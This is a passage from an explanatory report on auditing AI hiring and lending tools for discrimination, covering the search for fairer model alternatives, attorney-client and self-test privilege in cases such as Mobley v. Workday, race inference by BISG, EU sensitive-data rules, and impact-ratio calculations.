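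A European hiring platform with more than 10 million candidates and 60,000 active companies brought its lawyers in earlier. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes how legal researchers drew up requirements for fairness monitoring from the AI Act, data protection law and discrimination law. Computer scientists and the platform's staff then designed a monitoring system with the lawyers' advice, and the platform built it, including a dashboard. The monitoring system uses multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. This technology could give builders a group's results without exposing individuals. However, the project monitors a system already in use, and it doesn't settle what an American builder may do with the results.

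### How much performance a firm will give up

When a model fails the test, the lender looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described a method called drop-one, in which developers remove one input, retrain the model, check whether the gap shrinks, then restore the input and try the next. The method is weak when inputs overlap. Suppose the warehouse tool penalises career breaks, which more women than men have taken. If the vendor removes "years of unbroken employment", the model can recover much of the same information from the dates of each job. If the vendor removes only the dates, the model can still use the years of unbroken employment. Each removal barely changes the gap, so the vendor may wrongly conclude that no better model exists. Several interviewees considered the method inadequate for complex models, yet a former regulator said that it "tends to be as far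 as companies go".

A few firms searched much more widely, building up to thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2% of the best one. Others accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers whose baseline scored 0.5 on KS, a measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. They rejected alternatives that scored 0.49 and 0.48. Under a 2% tolerance, the 0.49 model would qualify if the firm meant 2% of the baseline score, and the 0.48 model would also qualify if it meant 0.02 on the KS scale. Lawyers reading such a policy may not notice that it has two meanings.

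Lawyers and data scientists can disagree about whether an alternative model performs "equally well". To a lawyer, the phrase can mean that the alternative serves the same business purpose. Some modellers take it to mean an identical score, and one interviewee had heard them argue that a difference of 0.000001 was meaningful. Differences that small usually disappear when both models are tested on a fresh sample. Another interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5% over time before they retrain it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. A firm may object that it doesn't want to start with a worse model and then lose more performance as the model ages, but if it will accept no loss at all, it should have to explain why in writing.

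### The launch decision

At the lenders in the study, the fair lending team advised the business side, which made the decisions. An executive could reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of using the original. Staff responsible for model performance and staff responsible for fair lending had to argue case by case over how much performance an alternative could lose and still count as viable, a question one interviewee called "the source of half of my misery in life". Executives had the final say on that question too.

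Executives answer for both the revenue and the legal risk, and US law doesn't require a company to remove every disparity, so there is a case for leaving the decision with them. But an executive who weighs the cost of a fairer model against the chance of being caught is less likely to choose that model when nobody is checking. Some fair lending staff resorted to asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the company was doing.

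Engineers can also mistake a lawyer's advice for permission. "Legal has reviewed it" may mean that a lawyer found no problem, or that a lawyer warned of a serious one and an executive launched the model anyway. The launch record should name the person who decided to launch, and include the lawyer's advice and the reason for rejecting any fairer model. A written procedure helps only if the company follows it. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a certification that each new lending criterion complied with the fair lending policy, but the state alleges that the officer never received one.

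### Records

If a lender wants to launch a model despite a disparate impact, its staff often write a business justification memo for the regulator. The memo describes the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results, and explains why the lender did or didn't adopt any fairer alternative. Several interviewees complained that such memos can become the main product of the work. One said that many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search more than a better model. A reader can tell a real search from a staged one by checking how many alternatives the firm tried and when it set its tolerance.

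*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that developers should write this documentation, since they know which trade-offs they made. It recommends making the documentation clear to non-technical colleagues, with visual aids such as a diagram of the trade-offs. Having developers write it makes sense only if they know the test results. At a firm that hides the results from them, the testers have to write part of the record. Lawyers also need to decide at the start which documents contain legal advice, because that affects what an opponent can obtain.

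The Earnest settlement requires much more than the code comments and version history that an engineer may think of as documentation. The company must keep an inventory of its lending models that lists the training algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and fair lending test results for each. It must test every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep records of its lending decisions for four years, appoint an oversight team with a named chair, and let staff report concerns without repercussions.

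Small engineering choices can also introduce false statements into a company's records. When Earnest's staff rejected an applicant manually, they picked the reason from a drop-down menu. The state alleges that versions of the menu left out some education variables that the models used, so staff chose another reason and applicants received inaccurate explanations. A lawyer could have caught the mismatch by comparing the menu with the list of model inputs.

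### What happens when examiners stop asking

Lenders did this work mainly because regulators inspected it. Financial regulators can routinely examine a lender without a complaint or suspicion of wrongdoing. One lawyer in the study said the firm searched for alternatives and documented the search more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid a lawsuit. Staff also used news of other companies' settlements to argue for higher standards at their own. One interviewee saw no regular testing in insurance, and the explanation was that nobody required it.

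Black and colleagues collected these accounts before the federal position changed. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Fair Lending* (2025) that examiners would no longer request or review a bank's analysis of its own disparate impact risk. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since stopped enforcing such claims too.

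If the interviewees described their motives accurately, lenders will now test outcomes less and search less for alternatives. They will probably keep reviewing inputs for longer, because the OCC still examines banks for disparate treatment. They may even separate builders from testers more strictly, since the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intent and a builder with access to race data could look suspicious.

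The evidence for these predictions is so far indirect. Place (2026) reports in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks ended lending programmes meant to redress discrimination before regulators forbade them in August. That suggests banks respond quickly to signals from regulators, but those programmes were about to be forbidden, whereas banks may still test their models. GAO, the congressional watchdog, notes that the CFPB expects its rule to reduce lenders' compliance burden but has no data to quantify the effect.

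Other pressures remain besides the Fair Housing Act and existing state laws. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two non-profit groups sued on October 29 to overturn the CFPB's changes. But lawsuits and state investigations are slow. The Earnest settlement came almost eight years after the company stopped using the college default rate, whereas examiners could have questioned the rate in a routine examination while it was still in use.

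Employers have never had examiners of this kind. The EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints, so the warehouse tool's vendor and its customers need other reasons to do the work, such as California's rule on evidence of testing. They could divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Data scientists | Lawyers | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and target | Propose a target and say what it leaves out | Check that the target fits the job or loan | Purpose, target and risk rating |
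| Data | Describe who is missing from the records | List the protected groups in each place of use | Sources and known gaps |
| Inputs | Calculate links to protected characteristics | Assign red, yellow or green | Reason for each yellow input kept |
| Metric and thresholds | Report sample sizes and margins of error | Choose the comparisons that matter in law | Passing score, review trigger and tolerated loss, dated before testing |
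| Testing | Save the best model, then test it and its alternatives | Decide who may see group data; arrange an outside review | Every version tested, with results |
| Launch | State what each alternative would cost | Advise on legal risk | Name of the executive, decision and reason |
| After launch | Retest yearly and after each change | Track changes in the law | Model inventory and decisions |

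## Keeping test results confidential or disclosing them

A vendor testing its tool for the first time has to decide how it will use the results. If its lawyers direct the test in order to give legal advice, attorney-client privilege may let the vendor withhold the results from rejected applicants, but it then can't easily show them to customers, regulators or a judge. If its engineers run the test as ordinary quality control, the vendor can show the results to anyone, but applicants who sue can demand them too. Switching later is difficult because a judge ruling on privilege will look at why the vendor ran the test.

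### What the applicants wanted from Workday

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on the confidentiality of bias test results in *Mobley v. Workday*. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the ruling the most detailed federal treatment so far of privilege for AI bias tests. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's hiring software screened them out because of characteristics such as race, age and disability. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

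The applicants asked the judge to order Workday to hand over the data, code and results of its bias tests. They also asked for its customers' applicant data and Workday's reports to federal agencies about its own workforce.

The applicants relied mainly on *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the facts behind them. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a tool rejected 60 women, the conversation is privileged, but the company must still answer truthfully if an opponent asks how many women the tool rejected. The applicants argued that test data are such facts. They added that data scientists had written the code, that regulations rather than lawyers had dictated what to test, and that Workday's lawyers were giving business advice.

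### Why the judge found the tests privileged

Workday objected that the tests were irrelevant, but Beeler disagreed. She found that they had "probative value" even if they were not the best evidence of disparate impact, according to Favro in *AI Governance*. The ruling therefore denies the applicants relevant evidence.

She gave three reasons for privilege: Workday's lawyers had curated the data, the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, quotes these reasons from the order. Workday also limited access to people who needed the material to give legal advice.

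Beeler answered *Upjohn* with an argument about curation, relying on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision from Georgia. The court held that raw data are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking. If the warehouse vendor's lawyers asked for a comparison of women over 50 at two sites, an opponent who saw the request could guess which claim they feared. The applicants' résumés and scores would not reveal anything about the lawyers' thinking.

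That reasoning fits the choice of data better than it fits the results. An impact ratio of 0.67 describes the tool, and an opponent learns little about a lawyer's strategy from it. The judge nevertheless protected the data, the results and the code. She also relied on Workday's own account of why it ran the tests, given in a detailed declaration by its in-house counsel.

### The fact sheet and the question of waiver

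A client can lose privilege by disclosing the protected material or by using it as evidence. Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it performs bias testing, and the applicants argued that the company could not both advertise the tests and withhold them. Beeler held that "invoking the mere existence of its bias testing outside of litigation" did not waive privilege. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be unbiased.

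The applicants' two other waiver arguments did not succeed. They said that Workday had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and had shown an external auditor 2023 test data for another feature, Spotlight.

### What Workday still had to produce

Beeler ordered Workday to produce its EEO-1 reports, which are federal workforce reports, and its documents for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which checks federal contractors for discrimination. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these documents are relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. However, the EEO-1 reports, which the EEOC has now voted to drop, leave out rejected applicants.

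Beeler refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract says that customers own their data, and Workday has no right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday for it. She encouraged the parties to work out the problem together.

The applicants objected to the ruling on June 12. On June 24, District Judge Rita Lin, applying a deferential standard of review, called it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". The privilege ruling stood, but Lin sent back the question of whether Workday possessed the customer data simply because the data were on its servers, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). In July the court decided that Workday did not possess the data, because they are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts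 forbid it to access freely.

Accounts of the ruling differ on whether Workday had to produce the data used in its audits. According to a summary of *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026), it had to produce the historical data. Houston Harbaugh reports that privilege covered the test data, the code and the results, and Maatman and colleagues report that the judge refused to order Workday to produce the test data.

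Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes November filings in which Workday argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contained no ages. Workday can make that criticism while withholding its own tests, although outsiders don't know whether those tests measured age either. Privilege is only one reason the applicants lack evidence. An order of January 14 in the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) refers to evidence "strongly suggesting" that their lawyers had neglected the exchange of documents for seven months. Judge Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether the applicants can continue as a group.

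### Where the protection ends

Other judges don't have to follow Beeler's ruling, and her reasoning depends on how Workday organised its tests. Four limits matter to a company that wants to copy Workday's approach.

- **Underlying records.** Résumés, scores and hiring decisions do not become privileged because a lawyer analyses them. Applicants can demand them from each employer.
- **Routine testing.** A company that tests every new version before release has a business reason to do so, and copying a lawyer on the emails won't change that. Favro contrasts *Mobley* with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which the judge treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as a business document although lawyers appeared to have been involved.
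- **Disclosure.** Giving the analysis to a regulator or another outsider can end the protection. Laws that call for regular audits also make it easier for an opponent to argue that a company tested in order to comply rather than to get advice.
- **Use in court.** A company that defends itself by saying that it tested its tool and found no bias may have to open the data behind that statement.

The last limit complicates the use of privilege in California, where a court can weigh evidence of anti-bias testing or the lack of it. An employer that wants credit for a test has to disclose it. If it keeps every result privileged, it may have little more evidence to offer than an employer that never tested.

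Deployers also face the problem that the vendor decides whether to disclose its own tests. Strydom concludes that an employer can't assume the vendor's tests will be available for its defence. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate for access to bias-test results before they sign. But the vendor has good reason to refuse, because sending its lawyers' analysis to hundreds of customers puts the privilege at risk. The warehouse employer should instead ask for a separate test that the vendor runs for its customers, and for the right to export its own applicants' scores.

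### The lenders' self-test privilege

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives lenders an additional protection, a privilege for tests they voluntarily run to check their own compliance, even if no lawyer directs the test. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) put this privilege into Regulation B.

Under the U.S. Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (2021), the privilege applies only if the lender runs the test, or authorises an independent third party to run it, to find out how well it complies with the Act. If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must also take appropriate corrective action to qualify, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15* explains. A test that finds no violation is also privileged. Tests that a government authority requires are not voluntary, so the yearly tests in Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts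 would probably not qualify.

The definition of a self-test excludes most bias audits. According to BankersOnline, a compliance site for bankers, a self-test must produce information that the lender could not get from its loan and application files. Mystery shopping qualifies because the lender records how staff treat people it sends to pose as borrowers, and a survey of applicants can qualify too. Lenders usually test a model for disparate impact by statistically analyzing existing applications, which does not qualify. A lender that ran invented applications through its model would have a better argument that it had run a self-test, since the scores would be new information.

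The CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact amended one clause on the scope of the self-test privilege, section 1002.15(d)(1)(ii), according to Winthrop's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B*. The change appears minor, since the CFPB's summary of the rule doesn't mention self-tests. In August 2026, the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* still required that a test be voluntary and lead to corrective action.

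The privilege covers only tests of compliance with the Act, and this limit may matter more. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test, so an opponent could argue that a test of disparate impact alone no longer measures compliance and falls outside the privilege. A test of whether loan officers treat Black and white callers differently would not be open to this argument.

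### Whether confidentiality produces better testing

Supporters of privilege argue that companies test more honestly when they don't expect to hand the results to an opponent. A vendor's lawyers can ask the engineers to look where they expect the worst gaps, such as among older applicants at the highest threshold, and the engineers can write down what they find. Without protection, the vendor that looks hardest for bias creates the most evidence against itself. Congress accepted a version of this argument for lenders. The law firms that recommend privileged audits offer no figures on whether such audits lead companies to test more or fix more, and many of these firms defend employers.

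Workday's fact sheet illustrates the drawback of confidentiality. Workday told employers that it tests for bias, but privilege prevented the applicants from checking which groups it compared, how large the gaps were or what it did about them. A vendor that ran one careless test could publish the same statement as one that ran a hundred careful tests. Buyers therefore cannot reward the careful vendor, which weakens the incentive that confidentiality was meant to create.

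Under the privilege Congress gave lenders, a lender that finds a probable violation must correct it to keep the results confidential. Attorney-client privilege has no such condition, so the warehouse vendor could find a ratio of 0.67, leave the threshold at 60, and keep the finding privileged indefinitely. A privilege that covered statistical tests but required correction would give applicants more in return for secrecy.

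### Testing on two tracks

Many lawyers advise companies to do both confidential testing and testing they can disclose. The law firm Ogletree recommends that lawyers scope and direct the first assessment under privilege and agree with the company on corrective actions. The company would then prepare any public summary or regulatory disclosure as a separate project. Houston Harbaugh likewise advises keeping tests for legal advice apart from tests for regulatory compliance. This separation lets the company look for serious problems in private and still have something to show a regulator.

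Private results can distort a public audit if the vendor uses them to choose what the audit covers. Suppose the vendor's lawyers test the tool on six jobs and find ratios of about 0.9 for five of them and 0.67 for warehouse supervisors. The vendor then hires an auditor to test only the five. Every number in the published report is correct, but a reader would be wrong to treat the report as evidence about the whole tool. To prevent this, the vendor should set the scope of the public audit in writing before anyone sees a private result, and the report should list the jobs it leaves out.

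Timing can also mislead. If the vendor lowers the threshold to 50 after the private test and publishes a ratio of 0.9, the report accurately describes the tool from then on, but it doesn't cover the applications of women the tool rejected at 60. The report should therefore give the version, the threshold and the dates it covers.

Companies can also fail to keep their confidential testing separate from the audit they disclose. If the auditor reuses the dataset that the lawyers selected, an opponent can argue that the company has disclosed it, as the applicants argued about Workday's external auditor. The auditor should instead draw a fresh sample from the original records. This separation makes repairs harder, because engineers need to know what failed. Each person who receives the lawyers' results for ordinary product work weakens the company's claim that it used those results only for legal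 advice. The vendor can have the lawyers request a change, then let the engineers run their own unprivileged tests of the new version.

If the only explanation for moving the threshold to 50 is in a lawyer's memo, the employer has to choose in court between revealing the memo and leaving the change unexplained. To avoid this, the employer needs a separate business record of the reason, written when it makes the change.

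## Testing when race, sex or disability is not recorded

An auditor can calculate the warehouse tool's impact ratio of 0.67 only because the employer knows which applicants are women. Many deployers have no such record for race or disability. US law generally bars credit card and car loan companies from requiring applicants to state their race, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Mortgage lenders are an exception, because federal law makes them collect this information. Employers are allowed to ask, but the hiring platform in *Co-designing for Compliance* worried that candidates would find such questions intrusive and trust the platform less.

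The auditor can ask people for the missing information, match them to other records, infer their race from name and address, or test the tool on a separate set of people whose characteristics are known. These methods are listed roughly from most to least informative about what happened to the real applicants.

### Asking applicants

Researchers check every other method against people's own answers, but some people decline to answer, and they may differ from those who do. *Co-designing for Compliance* distinguishes three situations. If declining has nothing to do with who people are, the answers still give a fair picture, but this almost never happens. If educated applicants answer more often, the auditor can give extra weight to the less educated people who did answer. If members of a minority decline more often because they belong to it, the auditor can't tell from the data how far off the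 result is.

Asking applicants about their race, sex or disability after the hiring decision removes the fear that their answers will affect it. But rejected applicants may see little reason to help, and nobody yet knows how much the outcome affects people's willingness to answer.

When the reasons for declining are unknown, the auditor should report a range. Suppose all 200 warehouse applicants are either white or Black, and the employer asks them which:

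| Answer | Applicants | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 100 | 60 |
| Black | 60 | 30 |
| Declined | 40 | 10 |

Among those who answered, the Black selection rate divided by the white one is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the 10 decliners who passed are all white and the 30 who failed are all Black, the white rate becomes 70 out of 110, the Black rate becomes 30 out of 90, and the ratio falls to 0.52. If instead the 10 are all Black and the 30 are all white, the ratio rises to 1.24. The report should therefore give 0.83 with a possible range of 0.52 to 1.24, because a reader who saw only 0.83 would think the tool had passed. If the employer learned from another source that exactly half the decliners were Black, the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1. Ranges like these can be too wide to act on.

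### Matching applicants to other records

Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina record voters' self-reported race, according to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026). Where the state allows that use, an auditor could match applicants to the voter file by name and address. This would miss people who aren't registered and produce some false matches among people with common names. The files would be of little use to the warehouse employer, whose American sites are in Illinois, California and Colorado. They are mainly useful to researchers, who use them to measure how often inferred race is wrong.

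### Inferring race from surname and address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Many lenders use it, and the CFPB used it in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally. It has four steps.

1. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau table, which gives the share of people with that name who belong to each racial group.
2. Find what fraction of each group's whole population lives in the applicant's area.
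3. Multiply the two numbers for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write this as

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)],

where r is the group, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and the applicant's area holds 0.1% of all white residents and 0.4% of all Black residents. Then

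- white: 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006
- Black: 0.40 × 0.004 = 0.0016

The sum is 0.0022, so the applicant has about a 27% chance of being white and a 73% chance of being Black. Based on the surname alone, white would have been the better guess. The second step uses the fraction of all Black residents who live in the area, not the Black share of the area's population, because using that share would count the size of each group twice.

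The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another, or when one racial category covers several ethnic groups. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The Census figures also describe residents, whose racial mix may differ from that of the people who apply for a warehouse job. The surname table leaves out names shared by fewer than 100 people, so for those names the method has to rely on the address.

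A version that adds first names still makes many mistakes. Xin and colleagues used it to assign 1.85 million North Carolina voters to their most likely group. Only 74% of the voters it labelled Black were Black, and their counts show that it labelled 32% of all Black voters white.

### How the guesses distort a gap

The auditor can count the applicant above as Black, or as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. This choice can greatly change the measured gap.

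Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people. In the rich one, 70 belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged group, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group estimates the rates as 100% and 0%. In their second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood.

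The table adds a third case, in which everyone lives in one area. Half have surnames for which 80% of holders are white, and for the other half, 80% of holders are Black. The lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, whatever their surname.

| Case | True gap | Likeliest group | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
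| Disadvantaged group favoured within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 | 18 |
| One area, white applicants favoured | 20 points | 12 | 7 |

Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerates the approval gap between groups when approval varies mainly between neighbourhoods, because it mislabels successful members of the disadvantaged group who live in richer places. Within a single area, it understates the gap because each label covers a mixture of both groups. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that it always understates the gap within an area if the outcome doesn't depend on the name among people of the same race in that area. Both errors affect a national audit, and the auditor can't assume that they cancel out.

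Using the probabilities removes the error caused by differences between neighbourhoods, but it gives the correct gap only if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their race. If white applicants are approved more often than Black neighbours with the same surname, the probabilities understate the gap, and this is the kind of unequal treatment an auditor most wants to find.

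Chen and colleagues found both errors in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using race inferred from location alone. Assigning each applicant a race overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using the probabilities understated them. The overstatement grew when they raised the probability cutoff for assigning a race. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%. An auditor who picks the cutoff after seeing the results can therefore partly choose the size of the reported gap, so the report should state the cutoff, when it was set and the share of people left out.

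Xin and colleagues separated the two effects using car insurance premiums. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mislabelling that only mixed the groups would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42 because the mislabelling also varied with local prices. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74 with self-reported race. Because the premiums varied by area rather than by individual, this test was unlikely to show the understatement that arises between neighbours.

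McCartan and colleagues' correction, BIRDiE, uses the outcome as well as the probabilities. In North Carolina, the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The most popular existing estimate based on BISG gave 24.1, and BIRDiE gave 48.5. BIRDiE assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This is often more plausible than the assumption behind the existing estimate, but a résumé tool that reacts to the names themselves would violate it.

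### Who gets misclassified

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that in North Carolina, BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. A Black applicant from a richer area is thus more likely to be counted as white. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that replacing BISG with a language model roughly halved this link between income and misclassification for Black voters in three states, but sometimes strengthened it for Hispanic voters.

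Marriage causes another error, because many women take a husband's surname. Dasanaike found that the version with first names correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women but 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women but 85.8% of Hispanic men. It correctly classified only 10.9% of Hispanic women in North Carolina who had taken the name of a partner of another race. Using their earlier surnames raised this to 50.6%. An audit of Asian or Hispanic women as a separate group therefore needs maiden names or, better, the women's own answers about their race or ethnicity. BIRDiE doesn't solve this problem, since women who marry outside their group may also differ in the outcome.

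Inferred race is also a poor basis for correcting a biased model. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a model can treat the inferred groups equally and still treat the real groups unequally.

### Disability and test sets with known labels

Auditors can infer race from surnames because families pass on both ancestry and surnames, and from addresses because American neighbourhoods are segregated. Neither method works for disability. A gap in a résumé could reflect illness, childcare or a lost job, so an auditor who treated it as a sign of disability would mostly be testing how the tool handles gaps. Sexual orientation is similarly hard to infer. Sex is easier to guess from a first name, and age from a graduation date, though both guesses can be wrong. Outside the United States, even race is difficult to infer because few countries publish the name tables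 that BISG needs.

For disability, that leaves voluntary answers or a test set with known labels. A vendor could pay people with different disabilities, and people without any, to take its assessment and say which disabilities they have, if any. The labels would be accurate, and the vendor could find out whether a timed test penalises people who use a screen reader. The vendor should report results for each kind of disability separately, since a speech impairment and a mobility impairment affect different parts of an assessment. But the vendor chooses who takes part, so the results don't show what proportion of disabled applicants a particular employer rejected.

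### The EU's exception for sensitive data

European data protection law places special restrictions on collecting information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and disability usually counts as health information. These restrictions don't cover sex or age, so the employer in Rotterdam can test for a gap between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. It can't safely rely on applicants' consent to collect data on their ethnicity, because people who want a job may feel unable to refuse.

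The AI Act already let vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends this to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not oblige them to test. The use must be strictly necessary, a limit that Europe's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep, according to National Law Review. The company must also meet six conditions:

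- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with current security methods, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can open the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
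- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data was not enough.

Because other parties are barred from accessing the data, an independent auditor may have to settle for group totals that the company's own staff calculate. Nobody can rerun the test once the data is deleted, so the company should keep the totals, the code and a description of the sample.

### Calculating with encrypted answers

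InfoJobs, the hiring platform in *Co-designing for Compliance*, worked with university researchers to develop a monitoring system designed to keep employers from seeing which group each candidate belongs to. Candidates would give their answers to a trusted third party, such as a research centre, whose software would split each answer into two numbers. If the code for a candidate's group is 2, the software picks a random number, say 57, adds it to the code, sends the employer the total of 59, keeps −57 and deletes the original answer. The two numbers add up to 2, but neither reveals the code alone. The parties' computers then jointly calculate each group's selection rate without displaying any individual's code. Candidates who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who answered.

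InfoJobs ran the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates in about 46 minutes. A data scientist spent about five months building it with help from colleagues, mostly joining data sources and designing the dashboard. On artificial data, the encrypted calculation gave almost exactly the same results as an unencrypted one.

In the trial, InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates could already give on the platform. The trial therefore provides no evidence on how many people would tell an outside body their ethnicity or disability, or what such a body would charge. The protection also fails if the two parties combine their numbers, and encryption can't stop a result from revealing information about an individual. If only one disabled person applied for a job, a selection rate of zero for disabled applicants would show that this person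 was not selected.

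## Calculating group differences from a system's decisions

An auditor who knows or has estimated which group each applicant belongs to can divide one group's selection rate by another's in seconds. Most of the work is deciding which decisions to count and judging whether chance could explain the difference between the rates.

### From decisions to an impact ratio

The auditor needs one row for each application, giving the job, the date, the version of the tool, the score, the decision and the applicant's group. The decision has to be the same event in every row. The warehouse tool passes or rejects a résumé, and later a manager interviews some of the people who passed and hires a few. *Questions & Answers*, which the EEOC and four other federal agencies issued in 1979 to explain the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, starts with the whole process for a job, up to the hire. The agencies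 would normally examine a single step only if the whole process had an adverse impact.

An audit of the tool has to examine the tool's own step, because later steps can hide its effect. If the manager hires 10 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women who passed, the hiring rate is 10% for applicants of both sexes, although the tool rejected 60 women and only 40 men.

Next, the auditor decides who belongs in the applicant pool. The agencies count anyone who has shown an interest in being considered, except people who withdraw. Suppose 20 more women started the employer's online form and gave up halfway. Without them, the women's selection rate is 40 out of 100 and the impact ratio is 0.67, but counting them lowers the rate to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.56. The agencies' definition leaves them out, but the audit should still report how many people of each sex gave up, since an employer may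 have to justify a requirement that discourages one group from applying.

In the agencies' example with several groups, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios relative to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate is below four-fifths. Very small groups can distort the comparison. If only three American Indians had applied and all had been hired, the highest rate would be 100% and the ratio for white applicants would be 0.60. The agencies therefore asked for the calculation only for groups that make up at least about 2% of the local labour force or of the applicants.

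The impact ratio is a poor guide when almost everyone passes. The agencies describe a ban on hiring people with arrest records that would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the ban as having an adverse impact. An auditor of a system that approves most people, such as a fraud check on benefit claims, should also compare rejection rates.

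According to National Law Review, the EEOC acknowledges in the notice of its plan to rescind the guidelines that other agencies may continue to interpret and apply them as before.

### Testing whether the gap could be chance

Even if a tool had no tendency to favour either sex, men and women would rarely pass at exactly the same rate, because the result depends on who happened to apply. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The usual test for two selection rates is the two-proportion z-test:

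z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

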